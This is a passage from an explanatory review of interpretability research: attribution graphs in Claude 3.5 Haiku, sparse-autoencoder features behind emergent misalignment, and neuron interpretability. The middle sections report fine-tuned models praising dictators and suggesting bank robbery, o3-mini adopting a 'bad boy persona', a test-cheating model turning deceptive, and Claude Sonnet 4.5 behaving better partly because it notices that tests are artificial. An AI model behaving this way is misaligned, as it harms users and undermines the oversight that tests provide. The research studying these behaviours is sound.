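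|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence for the two-step route, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". State features alone don't seem to be enough to produce the capital, since Haiku answered "Texas" when the researchers inhibited the "capital" features and the Texas features were still active. This makes it less likely that the California features simply promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. The last three swaps are weaker evidence because they needed much higher strengths. The researchers suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally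 into this circuit.

The team chose its labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the account to the results. But in *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They also tested whole groups at once, although a graph implies a prediction about every feature in it.

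### Features nobody had searched for

With a graph, researchers can start from the answer and follow the largest contributions backwards, instead of examining the features that fire most strongly on a chosen token. In the Dallas graph, this leads them to the Texas features, although the prompt never mentions Texas. The graph also contains a feature that fires when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features like this in the model's last layers. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common.

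Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". Researchers traced the contributions back from "rabbit" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. This surprised them, because they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the ending changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

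"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from that quarter, and even these accounts cover only a small part of what the model does. The method usually fails on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on unusual names or garbled text, and on answers that do not depend on one crucial token. It also has trouble explaining why a model did not do something, because the graph shows only active features.

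Some of the computation stays hidden in the error terms. For Haiku's largest transcoder, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. These errors compound along a route. If a fifth of the input to every node comes from error terms, a researcher who traces the answer back three steps can account for only 0.8³, or 51%, of it. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output leads back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. In another case, Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

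The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It doesn't show that attention picks out the word that followed "Aunt" the last time, a behaviour researchers had already explained in two-layer models. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

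Finally, the copy might produce the right output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a reasonable guide to which features affect which others. But when the team made the same change in both models, the models' responses diverged over the following layers.

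The cross-layer design may hide some steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on one layer at a time show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps into a few early features. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does repeat these steps, the graph leaves them out.

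### The time it takes to read a graph

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it with interventions can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. That is far less time than the months the Circuits team spent on ten curve neurons, but the result explains only one answer to one prompt. If unsuccessful attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means each satisfying account takes four to eight hours, before the checks.

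Researchers must also train the transcoder once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

Other researchers could soon draw such graphs without training anything. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it with Decode Research. The library computes the graph, displays it for labelling and lets users change features to test their explanations. Neuronpedia hosts a version that runs in a browser.

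That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly published replications and extensions on the site. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that the browser version could now also run interventions and draw graphs for the open model Qwen3 4B. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces attention as well, which addresses one of the main gaps in the original method.

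These tools make graphs easier to produce, but someone still has to label and group the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates the grouping. A language model writes prompts related to the original one, and the method groups features by comparing how they respond to those prompts.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both steps for Llama 3.1 8B, using plain neurons instead of learned features. They described each neuron by two profiles, one of how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and one of how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. To compare two neurons, they took the harmonic mean of the similarities between their profiles. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5, so neurons that respond to the same words but have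 different effects tend to end up in different groups.

Language models then labelled the groups. To test the labels, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already identified for the Dallas prompt and measured how well each label predicted the group's profiles. An expert's labels and the model's did about equally well on the first profile, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. On the second, the model's labels did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. But each of the model's labels was the best of 20 attempts, which gave the model an advantage.

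When the whole procedure ran automatically, it produced a group labeled "Dallas Texas". Ablating this group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. A person still had to choose the number of groups, which was 64.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five top examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then used these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into groups, added the remaining features in batches, and finally merged or corrected groups. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and about 61 cents for one with 585.

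They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped by hand. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. This test probably favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of descriptions, while people also look at how the features are connected. In a second test, the language model had to recognize text on which the group's features fire, and it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

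Patel and colleagues also ran their method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. It found a group for the state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the right features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the last, the graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found. It doesn't use the connections between features, or the layer and token at which each feature is active.

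Labelling and grouping therefore take people far less time now, at least for simple prompts. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which at their prices would cost about $30 to $60. At one to two hours each, people would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 then rated the graphs and narrowed them down to ten, two of which the researchers found interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins "to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

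None of these studies measured how long a person still needs to check the groups, run the interventions and decide whether the account is right. It is also unclear whether automation helps with the three quarters of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying account. For many of those prompts, the graph lacks the features that would explain the answer, and relabeling the features that are there cannot add them.

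## Finding the features behind a model's misbehaviour

An attribution graph explains a single answer, but in June 2025 OpenAI researchers used learned features to explain a change in behaviour across many unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues had found this change, which they called emergent misalignment, earlier that year when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other things.

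*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misalignment as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly. Ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The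 researchers measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 open-ended questions that a grading model judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that existed before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant. They expected the relevant concepts to have formed by then, so they used this one dictionary for every fine-tuned version. For each feature they calculated

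rise = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

over the tokens of the 44 evaluation prompts. They averaged the result over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Then they narrowed the list by steering:

| Step | What the team kept | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Train the dictionary | Everything | 2.1 million |
| Rank by rise | The largest rises | 1,000 |
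| Steer GPT-4o at one fixed strength | The features that caused most misalignment | 40 |
| Try 15 strengths for each feature | The strongest effects with at most 10% of answers incoherent | 10 |

Steering takes the most compute, because GPT-4o has to answer the questions again for each feature and another model has to grade the answers. Ranking the features first reduced the number to steer by a factor of 2,100.

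It also meant that nobody had to read the whole dictionary. The team had a definite question, so it did not have to know what a feature meant in order to discard it. It only had to know whether the feature had risen and whether raising it produced the behaviour. The researchers interpreted the last ten features closely. These are listed from the strongest effect to the weakest:

| Rank by rise on the evaluation prompts | Label | Rank by rise on the fine-tuning data |
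|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| 249 | Understatement | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | 316 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The shortlist had to be long because six of these ten features rank outside the top 100, as the first column shows.

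### How feature 10 got its label

The researchers searched WebText, an open collection of web pages similar to language models' training text, for the passages that activated feature 10 most strongly. Most were quotations from morally dubious people. In one, captured German airmen joke about firing on a crowd. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage. The strongest activations often fell on words that were not especially sinister, so the feature seemed to track who was speaking.

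In a collection of real chats, feature 10 fired most on jailbreaks and on text that users had called offensive. The team suspected that it responded specifically to jailbreaks that give the model a new character, such as one with no rules. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones and had another model mark those that described such a character. The feature's highest activation distinguished these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure better supports calling it a "persona" feature, because a feature for harmful requests in general should have fired on both kinds of jailbreak.

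Steering gave separate evidence. When the researchers turned the feature up in GPT-4o and offered the model a wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". The tokens whose output directions best matched the feature's direction included "killing", "attackers" and "executions". OpenAI's announcement calls the feature the "misaligned persona", and the paper calls it the "toxic persona".

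The funnel also found several related features without searching for neighbours. Three of the next strongest fire on sarcasm, and in chats they respond most to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. One of them fires on long passages of deliberately bad advice. The ten features have more similar directions than random features do, but are clearly distinct.

### Raising and lowering the feature

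Turning up feature 10 made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. Turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice. The team had chosen the features for their effect on ordinary GPT-4o, so turning them down in the misaligned models was a new test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. A nasty character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which also brings out the rest of its behaviour. To test this, they turned up feature 10 in the original model and measured how well the model predicted each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions improved on all the sets of bad advice and got worse on almost all the sets of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice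 can therefore lower the loss just by turning up this feature.

Some evidence also came from the written reasoning of o3-mini. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for insecure code or wrong advice, it sometimes took on another character in its reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

Feature 10 explains only part of the misbehaviour, though. Raising it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas raising the sarcasm and satire feature did produce more factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature instead. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

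### Detecting misalignment early

The rise in feature 10 perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. But the researchers had picked the feature partly because it rose in nine of these models, so new models would have been a harder test. Mixtures of good and bad data gave more telling results. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were wrong, or when three quarters of the code examples were insecure. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

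It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 questions too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Such features may also help people clean training data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing examples at random and about as well as having a language model choose which to remove.

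An auditor often won't know what misbehaviour to look for, as this team did. The last column of the table of ten features shows how they ranked when the researchers used only examples from the fine-tuning data. The four strongest features stayed in the top 100, but two of the others fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor reading down that list would still have reached the toxic persona at number 58, but would have needed questions that bring out the misbehaviour to confirm that this feature caused it.

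### What ranking by rise leaves out

A list of the features that rose most leaves out every feature that fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features that fell most. Several concerned advice or answers to questions. The one that fell furthest fires most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the paper labels it "assistant persona". Turning it back up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

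Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models did little harm when the researchers turned them down in ordinary GPT-4o. These features seem to protect against misalignment, but their absence doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. A search that steered only ordinary GPT-4o would have missed them, even if it had ranked features whose activation fell as well as those whose activation rose.

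The ranking can also miss a feature that was active all along. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid this by studying the misaligned model alone. They collected 35 prompts that it answered well on one attempt and badly on another, and scored every feature with a version of the attribution that Anthropic had used on Claude 3 Sonnet:

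score = ((g_good − g_bad) · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, x is the model's activations on the prompt and x̄ is their average over many prompts. The gradients g_good and g_bad are those of the loss on the good and the bad answer, and the loss is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. Suppose that g_good · d is 0.01 and g_bad · d is −0.02, so strengthening the feature makes the good answer less likely and the bad answer more likely. If the activations exceed their average by 5 along d, the score is (0.01 + 0.02) × 5 = 0.15. If the feature was equally active before fine-tuning, the earlier method would have excluded it because its activity did not rise.

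The 100 highest-scoring features included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest rises, and had a larger average effect. The researchers expect the gap to widen when fine-tuning is broader and changes many unrelated features.

Neither method can find a feature that the dictionary lacks, such as one that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once, is meant to find such features. It gives each feature one direction per model, so a feature that belongs to only one model should have a direction close to zero in the other. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours shared features, because they reduce the error in both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) says that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow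 fine-tuning makes.

Another drawback of retraining a dictionary on each version of a model is that the retraining itself shifts the features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this shift by retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model. As a similar precaution, Barez and colleagues describe retraining the dictionary in stages, changing first only the text or only the model, and then both. Researchers then attribute a feature to fine-tuning only if it appears solely in the last stage. OpenAI's fixed dictionary avoids the problem but cannot show features it does not already contain.

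### One feature, two kinds of misbehaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature scored highest in this model and in the bad-advice model, and it was also the strongest for steering in both. Someone who studied only one of the models could have named the feature after that model's fault.

The feature's top examples are long political arguments, while steering with it produces violent and inflammatory language. The chosen label, "provocative", covers both reasonably well. Steering shows that the feature can cause two kinds of misbehaviour, but does not rule out other effects.

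### Repeating the search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the study on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on correct answers in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject itself would cancel out. Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had nothing to do with misalignment and concerned matters such as the layout of the prompt. The researchers therefore used labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, including some features that had fallen, and steered with them:

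| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

An earlier study that selected features differently had also found three of the four effective Llama features. So the main finding holds in other models, although only a fifth of the candidates worked. How far a feature had risen did not predict how strongly it steered, and its label was a more useful guide. In three models, the team also steered with random features from the same top 200. These caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

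The strongest features in Gemma 2 and Qwen could make an aligned model misaligned, but turning them down did not reliably realign the models that fine-tuning had misaligned. A feature that can cause misalignment is evidently not always the reason a particular model is misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web pages for those that most activated the effective features, and fine-tuned the models on them. The target feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Rewriting the pages as questions and answers while keeping their human-written content did not produce coherent misalignment either. The team then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4% when the pages were random. These results weaken the case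 for using persona features as an early warning, since a feature can rise without misbehaviour following.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation in Qwen2.5 14B without a sparse autoencoder. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. This supports the view that the persona exists before the bad training. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention was not very selective.

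One part of the original puzzle did not replicate in Nadaf's experiments. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small and did not appear in the models' answers.

### Harder cases than bad advice

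Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. The misbehaviour was obvious and common, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the persona was likely to be among the biggest changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how easy such cases can be, using 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. The researchers averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Steering with this average made the models write text resembling their fine-tuning data, without the need for a dictionary. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace.

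Anthropic applied the before-and-after comparison to a model it was about to release. A shortlist is even more necessary here because, according to Anthropic, even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports which features training made more active in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One of them responds to fake or suspicious content.

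When the researchers suppressed features like this one, the model misbehaved more often, though no more than earlier Claude models did. In one test it trained a system on personal data marked "do not use", which it had refused to use before. Part of the model's improvement on such tests therefore seems to come from noticing that the scenarios are artificial.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered at their natural strengths, without steering. They took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and used the features to predict which were misaligned. The predictions were better than chance but weak, so these features explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another.

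## Reading the neurons of large language models directly

Researchers trained dictionaries of learned features because they believed that a language model's neurons were too polysemantic to interpret. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons and found many of them easier to interpret than expected. Neurons also have practical advantages: they require no dictionary training, they leave no error terms, and every neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original.

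### About 200 neurons for one point of grammar

ADAG, which found a "Dallas Texas" group in Llama 3.1 8B, traced its circuits through plain neurons. That is practical only if few neurons matter for any one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true by studying how the same model matches a verb to its subject. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does" rather than "do".

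The researchers measured the model's lead, which is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They chose a small set of neurons as the circuit and set every other neuron to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the lead that survives:

faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_model − L_none)

L_model is the lead in the intact model, L_circuit is the lead when only the circuit's neurons behave normally, and L_none is the lead when no neuron does. In the reverse test, the researchers set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, and the same fraction should be near zero. Suppose the intact model's lead is 4 and the lead with every neuron at its average is 0.5. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5 = 0.94. If the lead without the circuit is 0.6, the reverse test gives 0.1/3.5 = 0.03.

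To choose the neurons, they gave each one the score

(a − a′) × g

Here a is the neuron's activation on a sentence, a′ is its activation on a matching sentence that requires the other form of the verb, and g is the rate at which the lead changes with the activation. They picked the highest-scoring neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs.

About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. The count includes a neuron again for each word at which it is used, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Circuits of learned features needed to be about as large.

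Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the MLP's output, where W_2 has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those mixed values have to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves. The usual way of estimating g was also noisy, so Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps when estimating it, much as Anthropic does for its attribution graphs.

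A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can label, and making verbs agree is one of the simpler things a language model does. The result for the question about Dallas is more informative about what the neurons mean, because small sets of them carried out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those sets changed the answer.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

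Nick Cammarata was one of the researchers who made the cat-and-car neuron famous in 2020. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that they had misread it. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape common to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account in the Chinese technology press, reports that the neuron, 4e:55, also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

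The pictures researchers generated in 2020 had shown no such shared shape. Cammarata blames the method, feature visualization, which looks for whatever raises the activation most. Because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, the search tends to add bits of them to the pictures. His team instead kept the search close to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what lowers its activation most.

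The foxes, flames and water jets are the best evidence for the new label, because a neuron with one detector for cats and another for cars would not be expected to fire on a jet of water. It is less clear how a V shape explains the cat legs that also excited the neuron in 2020. "V shape" is also a loose label, since people can find a V in many photographs if they look for one. The curve neurons passed a stricter test, in which plain drawings excited 3b:379 far more than photographs usually do. The V-shape label could be tested just as strictly with drawn V shapes, or with cats photographed from angles that show no V.

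Cammarata also rejects the superposition interpretation of a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons. The circuit had introduced many readers to superposition. He and Olah found it in 2019, and he writes that it is the only one of its kind he has seen. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read the combination back out, and Cammarata now says none do. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera and pass that signal to later neurons for both cars and dogs.

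Much of the argument about vision models relied on these two cases, but there is other evidence for superposition. Elhage's group had observed small networks learning overlapping directions during training. According to the essay, real networks mostly do something else.

One of Cammarata's experiments tests this in the layer that contains the ten curve neurons. He cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. Each of the ten neurons then covered a wider range of related things, whereas a network that uses superposition might be expected to combine unrelated things in one neuron. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different angles. However, superposition is supposed to help mainly with rare features, and curves and circles are in almost every photograph, so a layer that detects rarer things would be a harder test.

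The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. So the layer was not bound to be unreadable for lack of neurons. The original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it, though he says that even their least readable neurons respond to subjects that are related.

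### One main job per pole

Cammarata calls this spreading recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires new uses that branch off from its existing ones. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it polysemantic. In a vision model, a neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers could spread to other yellow things, then to dogs standing in such fields, and eventually to broccoli.

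A researcher who knows one of a neuron's uses can look for the others among related concepts, but only if the uses grew out of one another and are not an arbitrary mixture. A few plausible steps can connect almost any two things, as the broccoli shows, so the claim that the uses grew out of one another is convincing only when someone has watched them appear during training in the order it predicts. Cammarata says this is now easy to do and that the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

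His estimate for language models counts poles instead of neurons. Many newer models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream, p and q, and have the activation

SiLU(p) × q, where SiLU(p) = p / (1 + e^(−p))

SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. It hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so p works as a gate. If p is 3 and q is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If p is 3 and q is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds its output direction in reverse. If p is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the same values of q give only about −0.3 and 0.3. A gated neuron can therefore have one function when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative. Each of these two signs is called a pole.

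From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% do two related things, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. His GPT-4 project in 2023 found at most 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and Anthropic's rater that year could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron in a one-layer model.

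The 90% depends on several choices, as Cammarata explains in a note. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other sea voyages and on steam engines, which a strict judge might count as additional functions. Another choice is what evidence to use. Some of this neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only earlier text. He estimates that about 97% of the strong activations he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples are small. He nearly left out the 90% figure, but put it back because early readers wanted a number.

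An estimate like this means little without the same audit of random directions, because annotators of BERT found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so even the remaining 2–4% is 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands.

### Dropping the weak activations

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong thing to study. Single neurons might have no identifiable role in the computation, each might fire on too wide a mixture of inputs for any short label, or the labels might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires.

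The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. A shared expert also processes every token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. Doing this in every layer raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

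If the loss was initially 2, a 2.9% increase is 0.058, and the probability that the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 6%. That is a small drop for removing more than nine tenths of the activations, but the damage to particular skills can be larger than the average. The researchers also report that they restored the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, in which both readings are negative. These activations are weak because the gate is nearly closed, so some weak activations apparently matter.

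The 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, which the researchers left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) corrects for this. The shared expert has another 512 neurons, so the model was keeping 832 of 4,608, or 18%. If the shared expert's neurons can be removed by the same criterion as the rest, the model needs 12% of all the neurons to stay within the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse, since it can do without 88% of its active neurons on any one token.

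Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence in the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations. They focus on these extremes, so their labels describe what a neuron does in about 6% of cases. Researchers who used sparse autoencoders defended their labels similarly, saying that strong activations matter most. For neurons, there is now a direct measurement of how little the model loses without the weak activations.

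### Sorting a neuron's uses by circuit

The next step was to find out how many different things each neuron does. A researcher who reads top examples has to decide whether two passages are about the same thing, and reasonable people will disagree. Goodfire's team instead traced, each time a neuron fired, which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits so that firings with similar causes and effects fell into one group, which they call a mode.

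Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their effect on the model. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so the second mode may have developed in the same way as "diy". A researcher who read only a few hundred firings could easily miss such a rare function.

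Sorting by circuit makes judgments about what a neuron does less subjective, but it also changes what counts as a single function. Two unrelated subjects can share a mode if the network processes them similarly, so a neuron with one mode may still look polysemantic to someone reading its top examples. Grouping by circuit is probably more useful for predicting what the model will do. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic by any standard.

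### Testing labels written by agents

Finally, the team had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a label for each. In one test, a judge model used a label to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

This test is easy because it compares the passages on which a neuron fires with random text. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado but has the overly broad label "US states". The judge will recognize every passage on which the neuron fires. If 2% of random passages mention some other state, the judge will wrongly predict that the neuron fires on those, but will be right about the other 98%. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, the label scores 99%. If the random passages were replaced with passages about other states, it would score 50%, which is no better than guessing. EleutherAI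 had found the same weakness in its own detection test. The 95% therefore shows that the labels name roughly the right subject, but not that they are as broad or narrow as they should be.

In simulation, which is more demanding, a model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation token by token in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers ablate the neuron, which makes the language model worse, then insert the predicted activations in its place. The score is the damage this repairs as a share of the most that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73%, which is what a neuron would get if ablation did 12 units of damage, at most 10 were repairable, and the predictions repaired 7.3.

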